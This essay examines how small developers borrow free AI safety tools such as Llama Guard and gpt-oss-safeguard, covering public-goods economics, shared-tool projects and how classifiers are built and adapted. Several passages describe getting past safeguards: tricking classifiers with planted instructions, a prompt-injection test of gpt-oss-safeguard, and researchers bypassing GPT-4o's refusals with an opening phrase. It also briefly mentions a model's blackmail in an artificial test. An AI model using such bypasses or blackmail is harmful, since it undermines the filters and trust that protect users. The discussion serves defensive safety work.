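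When there are fifty small developers, they take over nearly all the work. This result is doubtful for two reasons. The logarithm makes the first small part of a developer's own contribution extremely valuable to it, so the model rules out contributing nothing. The model also gives a tiny company the same private return as a very large one. If only the large developer has a private return, it supplies 11 units and the small one supplies none, as in the original model. That version is probably closer to the veterinary company's situation, because the company would win few customers by publishing research on classifiers. A private return for both is more plausible for a company like Mistral, whose customers choose between models and may care who makes good safety tools.

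### The case for openness

The makers' interests explain why they release tools, but don't show whether the public should want them to. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco to discuss this question at the Columbia Convening. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results.

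Much of their argument concerns cost. A developer that uses a closed model through an online service usually gets some filtering, while one that downloads an open model has to assemble its own. The tools it finds often duplicate one another or don't work together, which makes safety more expensive. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is unsettled, companies often add safeguards mainly to protect their reputations. Making safeguards cheaper and easier to install is another way to get more companies to use them. That approach suits a company like the veterinary start-up, which has little time and may have no reputation to protect.

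They also argue that openness improves the tools themselves. Outsiders can examine an open classifier, and people in different countries can adapt it to their own languages and ideas of harm. Some closed services give a tester only the final label, not the probability behind it, so the tester cannot calculate some standard measures of accuracy. A developer with its own copy also avoids unexpected changes to the model by a supplier.

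Most of this seems right, though people at the meeting had largely accepted the value of openness before they arrived, and François and colleagues did not measure whether products using open tools caused less harm. Their case is strongest for ordinary products because they focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, leaving aside determined experts.

### Making tools together

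Camille François also became president of ROOST, which launched in February 2025 to supply free safety tools to organisations of any size. Its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord, the game company Roblox and several foundations. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) put its funding at more than $27 million for four years. ROOST's stated aims include sparing smaller companies from rebuilding tools that already exist.

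*ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) describes several ways ROOST gets tools. Discord donated Osprey, which safety teams use to investigate abuse on their platforms. ROOST bought the technology behind Coop, a system for human moderators, from the company Cove. It has also revived useful projects that nobody was maintaining. Osprey now processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky.

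ROOST also runs the ROOST Model Community, where developers share classifiers and advice on using them. The community began with gpt-oss-safeguard and has since added models from Roblox, the Montreal research institute Mila and two small specialist companies, Musubi and Zentropi. Mistral added Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier for text and images, released under Apache 2.0. This smaller developer could have relied on Meta's classifier but built its own and gave it away, as one would expect under the joint-products model.

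The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched after the Hugging Face break-in, is larger but has produced less so far. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that it began with 37 partners and that its plans included no integrated platform or release schedule. By early August it had more than 120 members, including Mistral and Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Some of the contributions the alliance lists predate it, such as Safetensors, Hugging Face's format for storing model weights without letting the file run hidden code. In September, NVIDIA handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

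The Open Secure AI Alliance's most interesting proposal, described in *AI security has to be built in the open*, is a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. The exchange would warn affected companies and turn repeated failures into shared safeguards. A ten-person company that will never train a classifier could contribute if it is willing to admit its mistakes. Competition may discourage sharing, and Weatherford conceded that some members will always ask whether sharing is best for their own company.

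OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have not joined, though the first three have pooled resources elsewhere. They helped fund $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March. In June they joined Akrites, a project to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software, also announced by the Linux Foundation (2026). The laboratories use such software in their own products, so here too they are paying for something they need.

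NVIDIA also has a political interest in the alliance. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* urges governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on them. NVIDIA may well be right, but it profits from open models and is also lobbying. If shared safety tools help keep regulation light, part of what NVIDIA gains from its contribution is political, and the smaller developers who join help provide that benefit.

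### What the laboratories keep

If laboratories release tools partly for their own benefit, they will probably withhold the ones that benefit them more when kept private. OpenAI says its teen-safety policies do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. The *Financial Times* reported the same year that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay on publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI.

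Some of this is innocent, because writing up research takes time and a detailed account of how a filter fails would help people get past it. But there are commercial reasons too. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Publishing can also damage a company's reputation. When Anthropic reported that its model Claude had used blackmail in an artificial test, it drew a good deal of hostile press for a problem it had disclosed voluntarily.

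This selectiveness weakens the claim that laboratories are generous, but the view doesn't depend on that claim. It is more of a problem for the public, because a badly needed tool may bring its maker no customers or prestige. François reports that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, remain unavailable.

Releases can also stop. OpenAI can't take back copies of gpt-oss-safeguard, but it has no duty to update the model, and a classifier becomes less effective as people find new ways around it. Meta's reasons for maintaining Llama Guard were tied to Llama, but its newest models are called Muse. A smaller developer that treats a free tool as a permanent service is therefore taking a risk, though it isn't wronging anyone. ROOST reduces the risk by maintaining tools after their makers lose interest, but its initial funding runs only until about 2029.

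### Whose permission it is

A defender of the exploitation view could accept all of this and still say that permission does not make borrowing fair, because people sometimes allow things when they have no good alternative. But a laboratory that can keep a tool private does have a good alternative.

The objection is stronger in shared projects. ROOST asks users for improvements and corrections, and other members give their time. If a well-funded company builds its moderation system on Osprey, fixes a serious fault and keeps the fix to itself, it breaks no rule. But it leaves other members running a tool it knows is faulty, and they could reasonably resent that. They would have no comparable complaint if the company had simply used the tool.

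A maker can also excuse a borrower only from duties owed to the maker. OpenAI can let the veterinary company use a classifier without paying for it or sending anything back, but the company still owes it to pet owners to check whether the assistant recommends a dangerous dose for a cat.

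## The view that safety cannot be taken over from another developer

Nobody but the veterinary company is likely to check those doses. Meta doesn't know which drugs the clinics stock or what pet owners ask. A general classifier looks for content such as hate speech and weapons instructions, so it may well pass a polite answer that recommends ten times the safe dose. People who think safety cannot be taken over from another developer care more about this gap than about what the company owes Meta.

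Their view has roots in ordinary safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, and calls this "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, the setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", meaning it concerns dangers that don't depend on a particular product, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb. Llama Guard is upstream work, and the dose check is downstream.

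*AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects the claim that safety is never a property of the model. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product around it, and that deciding which takes skill. The reply seems right. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent is safer in any product, but only a veterinary company can decide when its assistant should tell an owner to phone a vet.

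A more careful version of the view is therefore that a developer can borrow a safety method but has to secure its own system. The claim that nobody can borrow safety is too strong. The two tasks differ in how one developer's effort affects everyone else.

### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

The alliance model adds up all developers' safety work, counting a unit from one developer as equal to a unit from another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the best-effort rule (his "best shot"), everyone gets what the largest contribution provides, and the rest add nothing. Under the weakest-effort rule (his "weakest link"), everyone gets only what the smallest contribution provides.

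*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on all the builders' work combined, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest part of the wall, safety depends on the weakest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best effort.

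Suppose three developers put in efforts of 9, 3 and 1.

| Rule | Protection | If the first developer adds a unit | If the third developer adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Best effort | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Free-riding is most tempting under the best-effort rule, because one developer's work makes the others' redundant. Under the weakest-effort rule, a developer that does less lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on players who moved in turn and found the predicted pattern of free-riding.

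Less free-riding doesn't guarantee enough safety. In the alliance example, the large developer values safety five times as much as the small one. Under the weakest-effort rule, the small developer stops at 2 units, and the large one does too because anything more would be wasted, although 6 units each would be best for the two together. They could also remain below 2, because neither gains by raising its effort alone. Varian shows that the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level. When costs differ, adding parties makes the problem worse, because it is more likely that one of them will find the work very expensive.

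A free tool can help by making the small developer's work cheaper. If it halves the cost of each unit, the small developer goes up to 4 units and the large one follows. The large developer's net gain rises by almost 5, so it would profit from giving the tool away if making and releasing it cost less than that. This gives the large developer another selfish reason to release tools, even if the borrower gives nothing back.

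### Sharing a method and securing a system

Discovering a method is close to the best-effort case. Once one laboratory has worked out how to train a model to criticise its own answers, a second laboratory gains little by working it out again. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that much of the cost of such research comes at the start. A smaller developer that insisted on inventing its own method instead of copying one would have to repeat that spending, and would mostly be wasting money.

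A second-best effort can still be worth having. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call such cases "better-shot" and give the example of polio, where the world gained from having both the Salk and Sabin vaccines. Two classifiers built by different teams may likewise catch different things, so Mistral's decision to build its own was not necessarily a waste.

Protecting the public from the least protected model is closer to the weakest-effort case. If the best-protected model refuses to help someone with a poison, that person can try other models until one complies.

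Securing a system also uses up resources that sharing a method does not. Blomquist and colleagues note that the expertise needed to apply safety knowledge is concentrated in a few institutions and may be rivalrous. An engineer who spends a week adjusting one company's filter can't spend that week adjusting another's.

Now suppose that the first developer shares its method, worth 9, and the other two use it in place of their own. It suits their systems less well. (The percentages are invented.)

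| Developer | Protection from its own method | How well the shared method fits | Protection from the shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| Second | 3 | 60% | 5.4 |
| Third | 1 | 20% | 1.8 |

The third developer still sets the level under the weakest-effort rule, at 1.8. It has gained from borrowing, and would have done better on its own only if the fit had been below one ninth, or about 11%. But the next improvement should probably come from its own work. Raising the fit from 20% to 30% would increase its protection to 2.7. The first developer would have to improve the method by half, to 13.5, for the same result.

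A method might fit badly for several reasons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a developer can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, even with harmless and commonly used data. If the veterinary company ever trained Muse Glimmer on its clinics' notes, it would need to test the model's refusals again. Also, when the maker of an open-weight model fixes a fault, the fix helps only those who install it.

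Published methods can also leave out important details. Casper and colleagues compare studies of filtering dangerous material out of training data. Filtering seems to work fairly well when developers remove material on whole fields of science, and less well for narrow topics or general behaviour such as toxicity. They suspect that success depends on how developers filter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used. The next developer may have to work out these details by trial and error.

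### Whether the least protected model sets the level

The weakest-effort rule exaggerates the importance of some models. A model that knows almost no biology adds nothing to the risk of a biological attack, even if users can easily get it to try to help. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ substantially in capability and risk. The rule should therefore cover only models capable of the harm in question. If the third developer's model is too weak to help a poisoner, the protection against poisoners in the example is 5.4, not 1.8. The same model might still be able to encourage a lonely teenager to hurt himself, which takes very little capability, so the rule would cover it for that harm.

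Capable open-weight models make this much less reassuring. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). This was one test, and scoring well on it is far from producing a weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier. It also includes a warning that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers released the weights, even with safeguards.

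How well these models are protected is less clear. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were testing their models rigorously, and noted that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. But developers may test without publishing the results, and some have published more since, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that even a lag of several months between closed and open models could be useful against AI systems that might try to seize power. If the developers of closed models had learned to make theirs safe, they would have about six months to warn people and prepare before an equally capable and dangerous open model appeared. This depends on closed developers solving the problem first, and the essay concedes that nobody currently knows how. The lag would also help more with some dangers than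 others, since six months is probably long enough to repair many flaws in widely used software but is not long to prepare for a new disease.

People can also protect themselves from a neighbour's neglect. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds part of the sea wall, and a low stretch anywhere floods everyone. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an islander can build a wall around his own land. On a square island divided equally between two people, this takes 50% more wall than building his half of the sea wall, because he must also wall off the border with his neighbour.

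A bank can do something similar by strengthening its own computers against hackers who use AI. The veterinary company's own checks also protect its customers from bad advice, however careless other developers are. People find it much harder to protect themselves from an epidemic. The weakest-effort rule is therefore most convincing for harms that spread to people who never chose to use the model.

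Arce and Sandler use the term "weaker-link" for goods that fall between a pure sum and a pure weakest-effort good. The smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones still help. In one of their examples, two units produce a benefit of 4 if two parties supply one each, but only 3 if one party supplies both. They class protection against computer viruses on a network as a weaker-link good, and protection against AI misuse is probably similar. A determined criminal will look for the least protected model, but many people will try the one they already use and give up if it refuses. A laboratory's filter therefore prevents some harm even when a less protected model is available.

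If the weakest efforts matter this much, it makes sense to hold every developer to a standard of care. Varian recommends a similar rule for legal liability, in which a court sets a level of due care and charges those who fall below it. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, a court can instead place the whole cost of a failure on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This doesn't generally work when safety depends on the weakest effort, because people who expect full compensation have little reason to be careful themselves. By the due-care standard, the veterinary company could owe Meta nothing and still be negligent, if it installed Llama Guard and never checked whether the tool worked on questions about pets.

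### What would count as evidence

If this view is right, borrowed tools should perform much worse when developers move them to a new model, language or product, and adapting them should restore most of the lost performance. If a tool works nearly as well everywhere, other developers can take it over. If a tool does badly in a new setting and adapting it makes no difference, the tool may be poor, or the task may be too hard for anyone at present.

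Measured drops in the performance of safety classifiers are the most direct evidence. The veterinary company could collect some by running Llama Guard on a few hundred real questions and answers labelled by a vet, adapting the classifier using half of them, and testing it again on the other half. It should check the false positive rate as well as recall, since a filter that blocks every question about medicine would catch all the dangerous doses. An improvement after adaptation would be stronger evidence of a bad fit than a low initial score, which might only mean that the vet's examples are harder than Meta's.

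The amount of work needed to adapt a tool also matters. If one person could raise the third developer's fit from 20% to 80% in a week, that developer's protection would rise from 1.8 to 7.2, and most of the credit would belong to the laboratory that made the method. If the same change took a team of specialists a year, a ten-person company could not make it, and doubts about borrowing would be largely justified for that company.

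## Safety classifiers: how they work and who builds on them

The work needed to adapt a borrowed classifier depends on how it classifies content. Llama Guard was trained on thousands of labelled conversations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the deployer writes, so the deployer can change the rules without any training.

### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to check conversations for unsafe content. Its input consists of a task (checking either the user's messages or the assistant's), a list of hazard categories with short descriptions, the conversation, and instructions for formatting the answer. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the code of each category that the conversation violates.

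*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. When checking the user's message, Llama Guard outputs "safe", since nothing on its list of unsafe content categories covers buying a tiger. When checking the assistant's reply, it outputs "unsafe" and then "O3", the code for criminal planning.

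A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. The probability that Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe" as its first word therefore serves as a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold at which its product blocks a message. As an invented example, suppose the advice to steal a tiger scores 0.98 and a pet owner's question about how much paracetamol would harm a cat scores 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the tiger advice, but a threshold of 0.3 would also block the question, leaving an owner whose cat has just swallowed a tablet without an answer. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate, so the veterinary company would want to test several thresholds on real questions.

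Some deployers do not see the classifier's score. Mozilla.ai, a company set up by the Mozilla Foundation, publishes code that makes safety classifiers easier to install. According to its *Llama Guard* page, the code returns a verdict and the hazard codes but no score, so a company that wants to set its own threshold has to get the score some other way.

The deployer also decides which messages to check. According to the description of Llama Guard 4 on NVIDIA's model-hosting site, checking users' messages keeps harmful requests from reaching the main model. Checking only the answers gives the main model a chance to handle a bad request well. In some of Meta's tests, checking users' messages prevented more violations but also led to more refusals.

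The list of categories matters as much as the threshold. Llama Guard 3 and 4 use 14 categories, 13 of which come from a standard list by MLCommons, an industry group. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* defines one category, "specialized advice", as financial, medical or legal advice, or answers that "indicate dangerous activities or objects are safe". The definition does not mention whether the advice is correct, so the classifier could flag the right dose of a dog's medicine as readily as a dangerous one. The veterinary company could delete the category, but it might then lose some protection against an answer telling an owner that lilies are safe for cats.

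### What Meta trained it on

Inan and colleagues started with conversations, published by Anthropic, in which people tried to get harmful answers out of an AI system. They kept only the first message of each conversation. One of Meta's Llama models then generated new replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled each message and reply. Three quarters of the 13,997 labelled pairs went into training and the rest into testing.

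Llama Guard was trained for only 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs, starting from the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. Most of its cost therefore probably lay in the labelling and in building Llama 2, which Meta had already done for other reasons. The labelled prompts were spread very unevenly across categories, with 3,915 for criminal planning and 89 for suicide and self-harm.

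Inan and colleagues trained the classifier to follow the list of categories it is given. In some training examples they removed categories that the conversation did not violate. In others they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". The model had to learn that a conversation about making a bomb counts as safe if the list covers only sexual content. As a result, a deployer can delete a category without retraining the model.

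A deployer can also replace the whole list. On a set of messages that OpenAI had labelled by its own rules, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when Inan and colleagues added two to four examples for each category. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856. The measure combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Meta was testing its own product, and the differences are small, but they suggest that a few examples in the input can help adapt a classifier.

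Developers can adapt Llama Guard further by training it on new data. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard and ordinary Llama 2 on ToxicChat, a public set of users' messages to a chatbot. Llama Guard trained on only a fifth of the examples matched Llama 2 trained on all of them. A company that started with Llama Guard in 2023 could therefore have avoided much of its own labelling, at least for a similar task.

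### A classifier that reads the deployer's policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It fine-tuned both from its gpt-oss models to reason about how the deployer's policy applies before giving a label.

The veterinary company might write a policy that defines an answer as unsafe if it recommends a human painkiller for a cat or gives a dose above the maximum in an attached table. If the clinics stock a new drug, the company adds a row to the table. Llama Guard can take new descriptions too, but Meta trained it mainly to recognise its own categories, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy it receives.

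The deployer can also read the model's reasoning, which may show that a badly worded sentence in the policy caused a mistake. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the policy.

OpenAI compared the two versions with Safety Reasoner, the tool it uses internally, and with several general models. The first column of the table shows how often each model gave the right label under all of several policies at once. The other columns show F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat.

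| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. A model that was right 88% of the time on each of six policies, with independent errors, would get all six right only 46% of the time. The comparison with the ordinary gpt-oss models is more useful. OpenAI's extra training added 14 percentage points for the larger model and nearly 12 for the smaller one, so developers get better results than they would by giving a policy to ordinary gpt-oss. The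 gain is only about three or four points on the other two tests, but the smaller version does about as well on them as the larger one, which helps companies with only one GPU.

OpenAI also admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. A large social network could probably collect that many examples, but the veterinary company could not, so a written policy may be its best option.

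Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that users do not have to wait. The veterinary company could do the same by checking every message with Llama Guard and sending only the answers that mention a medicine to gpt-oss-safeguard.

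Both classifiers are language models that read text written by users, so users can try to trick them, for example by including an instruction to label a message safe. Meta acknowledges that such attacks could get past Llama Guard. OpenAI tested something similar by using gpt-oss-safeguard as an ordinary chatbot and having a user's message tell it to write a phrase that its main instructions forbade. The smaller version wrote the phrase about 49% of the time, compared with 36% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this less important because the model isn't meant for chatting with users. That is reasonable, but a classifier still reads users' messages, so deployers should include some attacks of this kind in their own tests.

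### Borrowing the policy as well

Because gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input, developers can borrow a policy separately from the classifier. OpenAI's six teen-safety policies cover violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, role-play, and age-restricted goods and services. A company can use the text of any of them with gpt-oss-safeguard or with another model that follows instructions well.

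Suppose a small company sells schools an assistant that helps pupils write plays. It starts with the policy on role-play, so it doesn't have to work out for itself what a worrying conversation between a teenager and a chatbot looks like. But when a class studies *Romeo and Juliet*, the classifier may block love scenes and sword fights. The company then has to add an exception for drama, worded so that a pupil can't carry on a romance with the chatbot by calling it a play.

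A borrowed policy is easier to inspect than a borrowed trained classifier. A teacher can read the policy and change any sentence they disagree with, which nobody can do with the 89 prompts that helped shape how Llama Guard classifies self-harm. But a company in a hurry may still adopt OpenAI's judgements about teenagers without noticing.

### Large companies borrow too

Makers of safety classifiers also build on each other's work. NVIDIA made its first Aegis classifier by fine-tuning the original Llama Guard on its own labelled data. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 classifiers and lists each one's base model and training data. The table gives some examples.

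| Classifier | Maker | Starting model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | Meta | Llama 2 (Meta) | Anthropic's HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 (Google) | Anthropic's HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| NemotronGuard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | NVIDIA's own dataset |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mistral v0.3 (Mistral) | WildGuardTrain |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | PolyGuardMix |
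| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | In-house data |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | In-house data |

Meta and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest competitors, used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic had released for free, to build classifiers that they also released for free. If using another company's work without giving anything in return is exploitation, large companies have done it too. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, built WildGuard on a model from Mistral, a much smaller company than Meta or Google.

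Meta took fairly little from Anthropic for Llama Guard. It used Anthropic's questions but wrote its own answers and decided for itself what was harmful. A small company that downloads Llama Guard also adopts Meta's judgements about what is harmful.

Wu and colleagues list only in-house data for Llama Guard 4, but its training data probably includes some outside data too. Meta trained version 4 on a blend that included data from version 3, and version 3 reused the English data from the first version. Some of Anthropic's questions may therefore remain in the training data, mixed with a lot of newer material.

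Llama Guard and ShieldGemma may share some blind spots if both were trained on the same questions. That would make running them side by side less useful to a company hoping that one will catch what the other misses. Their different labels and starting models should reduce the overlap, and the company could check by running both on the same few hundred messages and counting how often they fail together.

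It is unclear how far this applies to Shieldstral. Mistral trains its own language models, so it did not need to start from Llama Guard. But a company that builds its own classifier can still use other people's labelled data, as Google did. Shieldstral adds the most variety if both its starting model and its data are Mistral's own.

South Korean researchers have borrowed from almost everybody. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, describe a classifier for finance, medicine and law by a team from the university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank. General classifiers can miss harmful questions in technical language, such as one about hiding high "haircuts" in the valuation of assets. (In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk.)

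Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms, mostly by filtering Wikipedia pages, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmful questions about them. GPT-4o tended to refuse, so they got round its safety training with an opening phrase that made it more likely to comply. Models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba then sorted the results into categories, and the researchers kept an item only if at least two of the three models chose exactly the same category. They also drew on public collections, including HH-RLHF and NVIDIA's second Aegis dataset.

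The code, the data and the finished classifier are public. A bank that wants a filter for questions about money can now build on them, and so can Meta or Anthropic. A veterinary company might use the same method with a list of animal medicines, although it would need someone who can manage a training run.

### Who offers Llama Guard to others

Many companies that handle Llama Guard are hosts, which run models on their own machines and charge for access. Cloudflare offers Llama Guard 3 for $0.48 per million input tokens, according to its *llama-guard-3-8b* page. The veterinary company's 50 million tokens a month would cost $24 there, compared with $9 for the newer version at DeepInfra. Featherless AI also hosts Llama Guard 3, and Microsoft lists it in its catalogue for business customers, on a page titled *Llama Guard 3 8B*. NVIDIA makes its own classifiers but also hosts Llama Guard 4, and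 states on the page that it did not develop the model.

These hosts make money from Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta gave away. This is less exploitative than it might look, because they charge for computing, and anyone who dislikes the price can download the model and run it. The hosts also make Llama Guard available to companies that have no suitable GPU. Mozilla.ai provides a similar service with its free code.

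It is harder to show that small companies actually use Llama Guard in their products, because a host's catalogue shows only that customers could. Meta's *Llama Protections* page lists partners such as Databricks, Snowflake and Together.AI, but not which tools they use. "Built with Llama" notices are weak evidence because the same words appear on products that use any other Llama model. Thinking Machines provides better evidence of reliance than any of the hosts, because it recommends a filter such as Llama Guard to those who run its model instead of supplying one.

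Hugging Face lists five versions of Llama Guard 3 that developers have trained further and 15 that they have compressed to run on cheaper machines. There are probably more, because the licence lets companies keep their own versions private.

### If the maker stops

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. SecurityWeek reported that it was released alongside a new version of Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several safety tools. Meta appears not to have released a Llama Guard 5 by October 2026, a long gap for a filter that people constantly try to get around. Several newer classifiers, including Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, did much better than Llama Guard 4 when Wu and colleagues compared them.

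The gap may exist because Meta built each version from the Llama model of its day and has since moved on from Llama to Muse. To make Llama Guard 4, for example, Meta took Llama 4 Scout, whose layers each contain one shared component and sixteen specialised ones, removed the specialised ones and trained what remained. Meta or anyone else could build a new classifier from Muse Glimmer, because Meta released that model under Apache 2.0, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).

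An old classifier can become less accurate even if nobody attacks it. Meta notes that some categories, such as defamation and false information about elections, depend on current facts. If the date of a vote changes after a classifier is trained, the classifier may approve an answer that gives the old date. Meta also invites users to report weaknesses and promises to consider fixing them in future versions, so a report may lead to nothing if no new version is released. Users could still warn each other, for example through the ROOST Model Community.

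A company that has downloaded Llama Guard can keep using it, because the licence has no fixed end date. One that rents it from Cloudflare may have to find another host or run its own copy if Cloudflare stops offering it.

A company can also update the classifier without Meta's help. The cheapest way is to rewrite the category descriptions and add a few recent examples to the input. If that isn't enough, the company can train the classifier further, and under the licence it owns its changes. The training run might be small, but somebody has to collect and label new examples every time people find a new way round the filter. The classifier is free, but for a ten-person company with a product to run, this work could easily become the largest expense of using it.

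Switching to another classifier may be easier. Mozilla.ai's code helps by converting Llama Guard's output into a standard form, so the rest of the product doesn't have to handle the original format. The company would still have to compare the new classifier's categories with the old ones. It would also have to reset any threshold, because a score of 0.4 may mean something quite different from one model to another.

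Users of gpt-oss-safeguard write their own rules, so they depend less on OpenAI for new ones. If teenagers invent a dangerous new challenge, a company can add it to its policy the same day. But if people find wording that reliably confuses the model's reasoning, editing the policy may not fix the problem, and the company may have to wait for OpenAI, or someone else with the skill, to retrain the model.

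The veterinary company should therefore keep its few hundred labelled questions and answers after choosing a classifier, so that it can use them to test a replacement from any developer in an afternoon.

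## Constitution-style training recipes outside the laboratories that wrote them

Constitution-style training, unlike a classifier, changes the model itself. Researchers at Anthropic published the original recipe in December 2022, and outsiders have since repeated it on small open-weight models, sometimes in their spare time. They copied the steps fairly easily but had more trouble finding a model good enough to judge the answers, and most tested their results only lightly.

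### One question through both stages

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model they had trained only to be helpful. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the new version advises against the hacking. They keep only the question and the rewritten answer as a training example.

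Bai and colleagues had a model answer 182,831 prompts, most of them model-written, and revise each answer four times, following one of 16 principles drawn at random for each revision. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with answers to ordinary questions to keep it helpful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answers each question twice. Suppose one answer about the wifi is a flat refusal, and the other explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. Another model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It then assigns a probability that each answer is better, say 0.2 for the refusal and 0.8 for the explanation.

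A preference model then learns to give answers scores that reproduce these probabilities. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the usual formula for the probability that B is better is 1/(1 + e^(a − b)). To match 0.8, the explanation must score about 1.39 points more than the refusal. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the main model writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

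Bai and colleagues replaced people with AI only for judging harm, and still used 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The resulting 52-billion-parameter model hardly ever dodged sensitive questions, and crowdworkers found it less harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm.

### What a copier gets

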